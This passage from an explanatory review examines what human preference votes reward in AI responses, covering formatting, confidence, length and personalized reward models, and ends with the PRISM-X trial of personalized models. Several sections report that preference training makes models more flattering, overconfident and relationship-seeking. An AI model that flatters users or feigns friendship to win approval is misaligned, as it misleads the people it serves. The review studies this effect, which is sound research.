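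Preferences about formatting were more consistent. In Community Alignment, a response in paragraphs was 48 percentage points less likely to win than one with bullet points. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text added 19 points. But in PRISM, where responses had only about 50 words, those without lists did slightly better, by 5 points.

The 19 points on Arena are hard to reconcile with the tiny formatting coefficients that LMSYS found. Movva and colleagues used later votes, left out objective questions, and adjusted only for length, not for which model wrote each response. If stronger models use more formatting, their wins make formatting look more popular than it is. Community Alignment avoids this problem because one model wrote all the responses, so its 48 points are better evidence that people like lists.

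### Why confident answers win

In most of these datasets, responses that hedge more than the response they are compared with win less often. For each feature, the table gives the win rate of responses that have more of it, minus the win rate of responses that have less. A difference of −14 points could mean that responses with more of the feature win 43% of the time and those with less win 57%.

| Dataset | Feature | Difference in win rate |
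|---|---|---|
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Anthropic's early data | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | An answer that depends on the user's circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | No personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |

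The PRISM results show that confidence is not always an advantage. Participants, who often asked about abortion or religion, disliked both responses that avoided the question and responses that took a firm side. They seem to have wanted a substantive but balanced answer.

It is less clear that people dislike doubt itself, because most of the features in the table combine an uncertain tone with a lack of information. Someone who asks how to treat a burn and reads "I'm not sure what you mean" has a good reason to prefer the other response, whatever its tone. A reward model trained on such votes may still learn to avoid all uncertainty. Movva and colleagues say this would fit an earlier finding by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues that training on Anthropic's data makes models more overconfident. They also cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) as an earlier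 study of overconfidence.

Prolific's analysis of HUMAINE comes closer to isolating tone, because it used a language model to score how well each response's confidence matched its grounds. On average, voters did not reward honest caution, and the better-calibrated response was slightly less likely to win. The odds ratio was 0.91 per standard deviation, which means that a response one standard deviation better calibrated would win about 48% of otherwise even matches.

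An experimenter can test such effects directly by writing the responses. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowdworkers, experts and language models deliberately flawed answers to compare, and found that these judges were too generous to answers with factual errors. A voter who doesn't notice an error can only go by how the answer reads. Votes on factual questions may therefore overstate how much people care about style, since some voters would change their vote if someone pointed out the mistake.

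### Why length wins on Arena but not in HUMAINE

Prolific estimated the effects of length, flattery and other features on 49,383 HUMAINE votes. A language model scored the conversations. The odds ratios below show the effect of a one-standard-deviation advantage in a feature, holding the strength of the two models fixed. The last column converts each odds ratio to a win rate in an otherwise even match.

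| Feature | Odds ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the user | 1.31 | 57% |
| Achieving the user's goal (substance) | 1.28 | 56% |
| Fit with the user's own situation | 1.21 | 55% |
| Flattery | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.96 | 49% |

Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.28, so length mattered as much on Arena in 2024 as substance does in HUMAINE. In HUMAINE, length itself slightly lowers a response's chances of winning. Both length estimates adjust for model strength, so model strength can't explain why they differ.

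The two projects probably measured different things. Arena counts tokens, while Prolific uses a language model to score surface features and describes the scores as proxies. A model asked how verbose a response is may react to padding rather than word count. The scores had a correlation of −0.02 with substance, which would be surprising for a word count, since complete answers tend to be longer. Prolific also says that people reward a long answer when the length comes from completeness.

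The verbosity scores also seem coarse. According to Prolific, only about 15% of winning responses were the wordier of the two. If every pair had one wordier response, the less wordy one would win 85% of the time, and the odds ratio would be far below 0.96. The scores must therefore be roughly equal for most pairs, or reflect only large differences in length, so they could miss the moderate differences that Arena's token counts show.

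HUMAINE's conversations are also longer than most on Arena. Its participants exchange at least three messages with each model before voting, whereas LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that only 18% of Arena prompts belonged to conversations with several turns, while 26% involved coding. Long answers may be less welcome when voters have to read several from each of two models. HUMAINE also pays members of the general public to take part, whereas Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models.

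Another possible explanation is that newer models already write long answers, so extra text may do more harm than good. But LMArena found its style coefficients fairly stable over time when it analyzed votes from April to July 2025, so any such change would have to be more recent. A cap on length like PRISM's could also hide the effect, but Prolific's report on HUMAINE doesn't mention one.

The difference in measurement seems the strongest of these explanations, because it accounts for the result without assuming that people's tastes changed. It is also easy to test, since LMArena has released 140,000 conversations with their votes. Anyone could have a language model score them for verbosity and see whether the advantage of length disappears. Only Prolific can run the reverse test, counting the words in HUMAINE's conversations, because it keeps them private.

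Flattering responses won more votes in HUMAINE, but adjusting for model strength lowered the odds ratio for flattery from 1.33 to 1.12. Prolific attributes about 60% of the original effect to weak models that happen to be flattering. That can't be right as stated, because flattering models that often lose would make flattery look less effective. For the adjustment to lower the odds ratio, the more flattering models must have been stronger on average. The adjusted figure doesn't depend on this explanation, but it does depend on how well a language model can recognize flattery.

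Prolific also claims that voters reward substance over surface by 2.5 to 1. The figure compares two kinds of votes: those where the more effective response won without being longer or more flattering, and those where the less effective response won and was longer or more flattering. Prolific reports that the gap between them narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, while the share of contests decided on surface rose from 6.6% towards 9%. If that share refers to the second kind of vote, the ratio had fallen to about 1.7 to 1 by 2026, and about three quarters of all votes were of neither kind. The odds ratios are more informative because they use every vote.

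Adjusting for flattery, length and unfounded confidence hardly changed HUMAINE's ranking of 51 models. Prolific's adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. A few models still moved noticeably, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from fifth to tenth. Style can affect training even if it barely affects a ranking. A developer who trains a model on these votes rewards flattery in every comparison, and if all developers do so, their models can become more flattering without changing rank.

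### How much people differ in their taste for style

Style control assumes that everyone has the same preferences for length and formatting. Movva and colleagues tested this assumption for features other than length, using Community Alignment, where many people had judged enough responses to be studied individually. They gave each rater a separate coefficient for a feature and estimated the average and spread of these coefficients. The method accounts for uncertainty in each person's coefficient, so inconsistent choices alone should not produce a large spread.

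In the table, a negative average means raters tended to vote against the feature. The last column assumes, as the researchers did, that coefficients follow a normal distribution. The 18% is their own estimate, and the other shares can be calculated from the averages and spreads they report.

| Feature | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Raters who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
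| Drafted texts in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No mention of food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Raters differed far more over paragraphs and lists than over anything else. Identifying a divisive feature requires knowing how strongly raters feel, as well as what share lean each way. As the last row shows, raters were split over whether a response should mention food, but hardly anyone cared much, so a developer would gain little by learning who preferred which.

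The coefficients can be converted into approximate choice rates. The paragraph feature was active in 16% of pairs, so its typical size on those pairs was about 2.5 standard deviations. At that size, a rater with the average coefficient would pick the list 72% of the time. A rater one standard deviation fonder of lists would pick it 88% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation less fond would pick it 47% of the time. Most of the variation is therefore between people who strongly prefer lists and people with little preference. Raters who favor paragraphs would pick them about 64% of the time on average, so few have a strong preference.

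These differences are probably real, since the features that most divided one random half of the raters also tended to divide the other half (a correlation of 0.77). Some may reflect what raters asked about rather than their taste, because raters wrote many of their own prompts, and someone who asks for travel itineraries has more use for lists than someone who asks about grief. Comparing raters on identical prompts would show how much of the spread remains. Age, gender and education also had statistically significant effects on the preference for lists, but Movva and colleagues don't report how large those effects were.

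An assistant could learn this preference from a small number of choices. The researchers trained a model on raters with relatively few judgments, then adjusted only its paragraph coefficient for each of the others, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved the AUROC on the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small partly because it is averaged over all pairs, including the 84% where the feature was inactive. Learning only about formatting is safe because it cannot lead the assistant to echo a user's politics.

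No comparable estimate exists here for length. Movva and colleagues gave all raters the same length coefficient, although length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data. Comments in HUMAINE suggest that people have mixed feelings about length. Participants most often praised models that write in depth for their thoroughness, and most often criticized them for "walls of text". Some people who made this complaint still voted for the long answer.

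If taste for length varied as much as taste for paragraphs, with a standard deviation of 0.42, Arena's average of 0.25 would mean that about 28% of voters prefer shorter responses. Under the same assumption, HUMAINE's near-zero average would mean that 54% prefer shorter responses and 46% longer. HUMAINE's result could therefore mean that people don't care about length, or that they care and are split about evenly. To find out which, researchers need many votes per person on responses that differ clearly in length. Arena has such responses, but its early data had too few votes per user.

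## Whether a few dimensions capture how people differ

Several methods assume that a few numbers can describe a person's taste, which would let an assistant learn them from a few of that person's choices. These methods work well on simulated users, but on real raters they have produced small gains or none, except for one large published gain that is unreliable because of an error in the code.

Even if a short list of concepts, such as clarity and accuracy, describes the reasons behind most choices, a few dimensions may not be enough to describe how people's tastes differ. If everybody valued clear answers equally, clarity could decide most comparisons without explaining any of the differences between people.

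### Twenty-one reasons for choosing a response

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer why voters on Chatbot Arena chose the responses they did. The researchers kept 18,319 single-turn English conversations in which the voter had picked a winner. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, both responses and the voter's choice, and it listed the most likely stylistic reasons. This produced 4,469 labels, many of them near-synonyms. GPT-4o then grouped the labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity applied to 48% of comparisons, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29%, and conciseness and relevance to 15% each.

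The paper's abstract claims that the 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but the analysis never compares individuals, so it can't measure how they vary. Elsewhere the paper describes the 89% as a share of the 4,469 labels, although by its own counts only 2,752 of them (62%) are in the 21 categories. The 89% may instead reflect how often GPT-4o used each label. Broad categories can also cover many different labels. The clarity category alone contains 474, including "situational awareness" and "visual or spatial imagery".

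To check the labels, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people 20 comparisons each. Participants saw which response most people preferred and ticked any likely reasons from six options. One option was a reason GPT-4o had given for that comparison, four came from other comparisons, and the last was "other reason(s)". Participants ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" only 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude from this that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real preferences.

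But the participants were explaining other people's choices after learning the outcome, and a plausible reason may not be the real one. Prolific found this when it tested a language model's explanations of HUMAINE votes.

The categories are still useful for describing what a model does well. GPT-4 ranked first overall, for example, but GPT-3.5 beat it on comparisons decided by conciseness. The reasons also varied by topic, with humor and engagement almost absent from conversations about computer science, so it is hard to tell whether votes for thoroughness and votes for conciseness came from different people or from the same people asking different questions. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that future work could describe each user as a combination of the categories, which would begin to test the second claim.

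### How shared directions can represent different tastes

The usual way to model differences between people with a few numbers is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here r_u(x, y) is the score that user u would give to response y to prompt x. A language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, e(x, y), of perhaps 4,096 numbers. All users share the table V, which has one column for each of a few reward directions. Multiplying the embedding by V gives the response one score per direction. The weights in w_u represent how much the user cares about each direction, and the weighted sum is the user's overall score. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the gap between two responses' overall scores into the probability that the user chooses one over the other.

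Suppose there are two directions, detail and warmth. One user weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and another weights them 0.2 and 0.8.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | First user's score | Second user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first user's score for A is 1.2 higher than for B, so this user picks A 77% of the time. The second user's score for B is higher by the same amount, so this user picks B 77% of the time.

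With eight shared directions, a model has to learn only eight weights for each person, instead of 4,096, from perhaps a few dozen choices. For a new user, V stays fixed and the model learns only that user's weights. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict a person's tastes from those of other people.

In practice, training finds whatever directions best predict people's choices, without labels such as "detail" or "warmth". If weights can be positive or negative, many different sets of directions give identical predictions. A good fit would therefore suggest how many dimensions are needed, but not what they are.

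*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposed this model at about the same time. The main difference is that LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In LoRe, two people can disagree about how much a direction matters but not about whether it is good or bad, so the model needs two opposite directions to represent one person who likes long answers and another who likes short ones.

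Barreto and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. They derived a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, this limit never falls to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. It is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. But one comparison is not enough to estimate a person's weights or check whether their choices are consistent. A dataset for personalization therefore needs many raters, at least some of whom make many comparisons.

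### Results with simulated users

Most of this approach's successes come from simulated users. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and created users who either liked or disliked each one. Their model had to infer the features from the users' choices. Given ten choices by a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices on other pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed no better than chance when given ten choices as examples.

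The researchers also took a model trained on pooled choices, without data on who made each one, and adjusted only its final layer for each user. The adjusted model did no better than the original. Training on pooled choices may therefore discard the features that distinguish people's preferences.

An experiment headed "Modelling groups of real users" used existing reward models in place of users. These models had learned from human choices, but each reflects the average of many people. The researchers kept only examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, then tried to predict the choices of a reward model left out of training. Their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. They conjecture that its advantage would be larger with real people, because averaging hides some differences in taste. But it could also be smaller, because people, unlike reward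 models, often score the same response differently each time.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users, each of whom scored responses by a weighted average of ten reward models' scores. When most users closely followed a single reward model, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices correctly and a pooled model 86.4%. When the weights were more even, the gap narrowed, with LoRe at 96.0% and the pooled model at 93.2%. LoRe assumes that each user's preferences are a weighted average of shared reward functions, which is exactly how these users were built. The results therefore show that LoRe can learn such preferences, but they are not evidence that real people have them.

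### Results with real raters

Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the model on 20 workers and adapted it to the other 20, using 50 comparisons from each. When training used 100 comparisons per worker, LoRe correctly predicted 65.6% of choices and the pooled model 60.0%. With 150 per worker, LoRe predicted 66.5% and the pooled model 63.7%. The extra data halved LoRe's lead, so some of that lead may have come from learning the workers' shared preferences more efficiently rather than learning how they differed.

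LoRe's reported accuracy on PRISM was 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for the pooled model, but these figures are unreliable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) identified an error in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Correcting the error cut accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

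LoRe's researchers privately told Eldagla and colleagues that the error had affected LoRe's published accuracies. The error may not fully explain the original 8.5-point gain, because a pooled model trained on the same data could also have used the brackets, yet its reported accuracy was only 62.5%. Even so, the gain can't count as evidence that a few dimensions capture people's tastes. Eldagla and colleagues don't say whether the error also affected the Reddit experiment.

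*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) represents each user with words rather than weights. A language model guesses why the user made certain choices and keeps the explanations that best predict the user's other choices. It then writes a short description of the user, called a persona, and selects the most informative past choices as examples.

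They tested the method on a benchmark of 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. They kept only prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalization and pairs of responses on which five language-model judges disagreed. The table shows how often their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, predicted the user's choice.

| Information about the user | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
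| Demographics | – | 53.9% ± 1.2 |
| Persona | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 53.8% ± 1.3 |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.8% ± 1.3 |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.0% ± 1.3 |

Past choices helped, but personas and demographics did not. Smaller models sometimes did better with a persona, so this result doesn't show that describing people in words never helps. Three existing types of personalized reward model, which learn from the data rather than from a prompt, predicted between 54% and 58% of choices on PRISM.

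A participant's past choices reveal preferences that PRISM participants generally share, such as a dislike of refusals, so the gain from using those choices is not necessarily evidence of personal taste. A language model that hasn't been trained on PRISM could learn these shared preferences from anyone's choices. One way to separate them from personal taste is to predict a person's choices from what a model has learned about somebody else.

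### Separating shared taste from personal taste

Eldagla and colleagues made this comparison with a method called Reward Basis Decomposition, which splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how user u departs from it. Multiplied by V, they correspond to the shared and personal components of a rating. Training penalizes large values of both, so δ_u stays small unless the user's choices justify a larger one. Setting every δ_u to zero after training shows how much the personal part contributes to the predictions.

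The researchers applied the method to 1,029 PRISM participants and 200 Community Alignment raters sampled from those with at least 50 usable pairs in English. They took the embeddings from Skywork, an existing reward model, which they left unchanged.

On Community Alignment, Skywork itself predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and the new method about 67.0%. LoRe, run on the same corrected data, predicted only 60.8%. It had memorized its training data, where it predicted 99.5% of choices.

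The new method's entire three-point gain came from the shared part. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Varying the number of directions from 1 to 20 also made little difference to the gain.

Eldagla and colleagues checked several possible explanations. The penalty might have kept the personal part too small, but removing the penalty didn't help. Some raters might have had too little data, but the personal part didn't help even among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the direction fitted to a person predicted that person's choices about as well as one fitted to another user chosen at random.

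They also tested the method on new users, which is the situation an assistant would face. They trained it on 140 Community Alignment raters, then learned only the personal weights of the other 60.

| Pairs from each new user | Accuracy with shared part only | Accuracy after adapting | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
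| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to these users never improved predictions and may have made them slightly worse. With only five or ten pairs, the model probably fit chance patterns rather than personal taste.

The shared part, by contrast, was stable. The researchers divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. Averages over about 470 people are stable even when tastes differ widely, so this doesn't mean that individuals agree.

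The shared part was also specific to the dataset. A direction learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than Skywork did without any adjustment. The two datasets differ in their raters, prompts and responses, so this result can't show which difference matters most.

### Recovering differences planted in the data

A method that finds no personal differences may be unable to detect them. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users with different tastes and had them all judge responses from the same pool. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one test, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over several runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

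They then split PRISM users into two groups, assigned the groups opposite tastes along one direction, and altered the real embeddings so that users' choices reflected those tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with roughly 15 pairs per person, about as many as in the real data. The method can therefore detect strong differences from that many pairs.

These tests were easier than the real task. The simulated users never changed their minds, and the researchers left out pairs on which those users were nearly indifferent. In the PRISM test, even the weakest planted difference was half the size of a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. A mild preference for warmth, in someone who often chooses inconsistently, would be much harder to find.

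Second, every planted taste was a direction in Skywork's embeddings, so the embeddings had the information needed to find it. Real tastes may depend on features that the embeddings represent poorly. Skywork learned from pooled choices, and simulations by Barreto and colleagues suggest that such training can lose the features that divide people. Poor representation is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the embeddings clearly distinguished responses by simple qualities such as formatting and confidence.

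### Why real differences may barely improve predictions

Other evidence from Community Alignment suggests that its raters do have different tastes. Movva and colleagues found that the raters varied widely in how much they preferred lists to paragraphs.

Even a perfect model of this preference would add little to overall accuracy. About 18% of raters favored paragraphs. The two responses clearly differed in their use of paragraphs in 16% of pairs, and on those pairs these raters would choose the response with paragraphs about 64% of the time. If nothing else affected their choices, a model that identified these raters would predict 64% of those choices correctly instead of 36%. Across all raters and pairs, accuracy would rise by 0.28 × 0.18 × 0.16, or 0.8 percentage points. In a sample of 200 people, only about 36 would favor paragraphs, and Reward Basis Decomposition would have to find the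 preference on its own, so it could easily miss a difference that matters to them.

The number of choices per person is another limit. PRISM has a median of only 15 held-out pairs per person. The Community Alignment sample has a median of 225 pairs, but these probably come from fewer decisions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports a median of 67 comparisons per rater. If raters chose the best of four responses in each comparison, each choice produced three pairs, and 225 pairs represent about 75 decisions.

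*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates how much people vary in the weight they give to six features of responses, but the estimates are uncertain. For four of the features, including caution and informational density, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The estimated variance for coherence is 12.8, with an interval from 1.6 to 24.7. These data are compatible with people being nearly alike or substantially different.

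People may also differ in ways that no small set of dimensions can capture. In the survey retest by Ahn and colleagues, most stable differences between people were specific to particular questions. If most stable differences in preferences over AI responses are likewise specific to particular responses, the personal component could be large and a few weights per person would still predict little of it.

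Eldagla and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out individual preferences. They tested one type of model on two datasets, using embeddings from one reward model. The ±0.0019 covers only variation between training runs on the same 200 Community Alignment raters, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different 200. A stronger test would collect more choices from each person, repeat some of them, and use information about who made each choice when learning the embeddings. Predicting past choices better may not lead to better responses, so personalized models also need live tests such as PRISM-X, in which returning participants judge the models' responses.

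## The PRISM-X trial of personalized models on returning participants

*PRISM-X* tested personalized models on the people whose ratings had trained them. Participants preferred these models to a generic one, but a model trained on everybody's ratings did almost as well, so learning each person's tastes added little.

### How the trial worked

In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants returned. They came from 52 countries, though about two fifths were born in the UK or the US. Each of them compared four models:

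- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small for a chat assistant
- a pooled model, which is the same Llama after further training on all PRISM participants' preferences
- a personalized model, trained on the same data but with information about who made each choice
- a prompted model, which is a Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received a description of the participant in its instructions

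Participants completed four rounds. Three repeated the instructions from PRISM (to talk about anything, something important to the participant, or something controversial), and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each round, the participant typed a prompt, saw one response from each model side by side and picked a favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Participants didn't know which model was which, and the labels changed each round.

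The trial can measure how much more participants like a model, on average, when it has learned from their own ratings. Like PRISM, it can't measure how often participants agree with each other, because they wrote their own prompts.

### How the personalized model learned from each user

Both trained models learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without first building a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but takes each response's score from the language model itself. The score rises as training makes the model more likely to write that response. In this trial, it was half the natural logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability before training. If training makes the preferred response four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, their scores differ by 1.04, and the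 formula gives the person's actual choice a 74% probability. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The personalized model also has an embedding for each user, made of ten vectors placed before the prompt. These work like ten extra words, but they are learned from the user's choices. Each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of ten sets shared by all users, so the method, like LoRe, describes a person's taste with only a few weights.

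Half of the training objective measures how well the model predicts a person's choices using that person's own embedding, and the other half uses a generic embedding that stands for an unknown user. The generic half lets the model serve people it has no data on, but it also rewards learning what people have in common.

### A small advantage over pooled training

The table shows first choices as percentages and the other results relative to the generic model. The bids are the most that participants said they would pay for a weekly subscription.

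| Measure | Personalized | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite first response | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | × 1.70 | × 1.60 | × 1 | × 0.80 |
| Rating of the conversation | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly bid | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Both trained models, personalized and pooled, clearly beat the generic one on every measure, but the gap between the two was small. Based on the percentages, people choosing between the two models' first responses would pick the personalized model's about 53% of the time. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the final rankings, the personalized model beat the pooled one 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

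Only the ratings showed a significant gap between the personalized and pooled models, and its size, 1.46 points, depends on how the researchers handled technical failures. A model failed to respond at some point in 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed most often. The main analysis adjusts for a failure's average effect on ratings, which it assumes is the same for every model. When the researchers instead dropped every round that contained a failure, the personalized model led by about 0.7 points. Dropping every participant who had experienced a failure reduced the lead to about 0.4. The personalized model's small advantage in first choices hardly changed when they dropped the affected rounds.

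Participants also picked the response that felt most personalized to them, and 79.4% of the time it was the one they liked best. They picked the pooled model's responses as most personalized almost as often as the personalized model's, although the pooled model had no information about them. People seem to describe a response they like as personalized, so a user's feeling that an assistant understands them is poor evidence that it has learned their tastes.

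The prompted model did worse than the generic one, even though some versions received a summary of the participant's past choices as well as their demographics. In the regressions, these versions differed by less than one point from those given only demographics, but the paper also reports average ratings of 59 and 52, which are hard to reconcile with such a small difference. The researchers caution that they used small models and hadn't optimized the prompts, so commercial assistants may make better use of a profile.

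### Results by type of conversation

The benefit of training did not vary significantly between the four subjects. It extended to emotional wellbeing, which was not a subject in the training data. The table gives each trained model's lead over the generic model in rating points.

| Subject | Personalized | Pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 3.7 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| Emotional wellbeing | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
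| Something important to the participant | 6.7 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Something controversial | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The estimated difference is largest for controversial subjects, where personalization would be expected to help most, and absent when people could talk about anything. But each difference has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so chance could easily have produced this order. A trial with several times as many conversations could test whether the order holds.

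### Longer and more flattering responses

The researchers told every model to answer in around 50 words, but training still lengthened the responses. First responses averaged about 355 characters for both trained models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that participants would choose a response by 1.57. At that rate, the 49 characters, or about eight words, that the trained models added over the generic model would multiply their odds by 1.25.

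| Advantage over the generic model | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length | Personalized | Personalized, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favorite first response | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Odds of ranking first at the end | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating points | 4.33 | 2.54 | 5.78 | 3.26 |

Length accounts for nearly all of the pooled model's advantage in first choices and most of both models' advantage in the final rankings. It also explains why the prompted model lost so many choices, though not all of its lower ratings. Adjusting for length may overcorrect the rankings and ratings, which participants gave after the full conversation, because people may talk longer with a model they already like.

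The researchers take the personalized model's remaining advantage as a sign that it learned individual tastes beyond a preference for longer text. Participants' first choices give this some support, because the two trained models' first responses were equally long on average. But after the adjustment, the models have identical odds of ranking first, and their ratings differ by only 0.7 points.

These results also bear on why longer responses win votes on Arena but not in HUMAINE. Like HUMAINE's participants, those in *PRISM-X* came from Prolific and talked with each model over several turns, yet they favored longer responses. The researchers counted characters instead of asking a language model how wordy a response was, which fits the view that HUMAINE's result differs because of its measurements. But with a 50-word target, no response was long enough to become a wall of text, so participants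 may have just welcomed a little more detail.

To see what else had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training raised scores for flattery (including excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences) by 0.63, and specific, tailored content by 0.46. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of any of these traits, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

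Multiplying each change by its association with ratings gives a rough estimate of how much it mattered. Specific content accounts for about 2.2 points, length for 1.9, flattery for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. Together they account for 6.0 of the 6.9 points separating the two trained models from the other two. The calculation treats these associations as causes, which the trial didn't establish, but it suggests that training mostly gave people more of what they generally like.

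The personalized model scored highest on flattery, relationship-seeking and specific content. Part of its small lead over the pooled model could come from a widely shared preference for these traits rather than from a better fit to each user. The researchers also warn that people reward flattery and apparent friendship after a few minutes but may be worse off after months of them.

### Whether participants' preferences lasted

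Participants used AI much more often by the second study. Daily users rose from 5.3% to 32.3% of the returning group, and people who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. The researchers showed participants the instructions that each had written for an AI in 2023, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still represented their preferences. When invited to edit the text, 46.8% did, changing 121 characters on average.

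The researchers also used a language model to sort the requests in the old and new instructions into 20 groups. Only requests for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

The 92% figure probably overstates how stable people's preferences are. Showing people their own earlier answer encourages them to agree with it, much as most participants in *Aligning to Illusions* accepted swapped choices as their own. Many of the instructions also cover things almost everyone wants, such as accuracy and politeness, so a participant might have endorsed a stranger's instructions nearly as readily. Asking people to write new instructions before showing them the old ones would be a harder test.

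Stable instructions also don't guarantee stable choices between responses. The trial's only measure of consistency in such choices compares two judgments from the same session. Participants ranked four conversations and then rated them, and the conversation they ranked first also received their highest rating in 68.8% of rounds. Excluding ties, the rankings and ratings put about 78% of pairs of conversations in the same order.

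People made both judgments within minutes and could remember the ranking when they moved the sliders, so this isn't a retest. Judgments weeks apart would probably match less often. But some mismatches may come from the change of method, or from participants liking two conversations equally. We can't tell from the figure how much of the disagreement between people is lasting.

### How well simulated users stood in for people

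Because researchers often test personalization on simulated users, the trial also had GPT-4o play each participant. It received the person's demographics, self-description and instructions for an AI. In one simulation, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models on the same topics.

The simulated users' average preferences for the four models closely matched people's, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. This is a lenient test because there were only four models, and people liked two of them about equally. Given the participants' own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalization.

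Individual predictions were much weaker. After reading the real conversations, GPT-4o identified the participant's favorite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations, it was right 32.3% of the time, barely better than the roughly 31% it would have scored by always choosing the personalized model, which was the most popular.

The researchers treat people's 68.8% self-consistency as a ceiling for these predictions, but a model that always predicted a person's usual choice could exceed it. The trial also didn't test whether GPT-4o would do as well with another person's profile, so even the 40.1% may reflect tastes that most people share.

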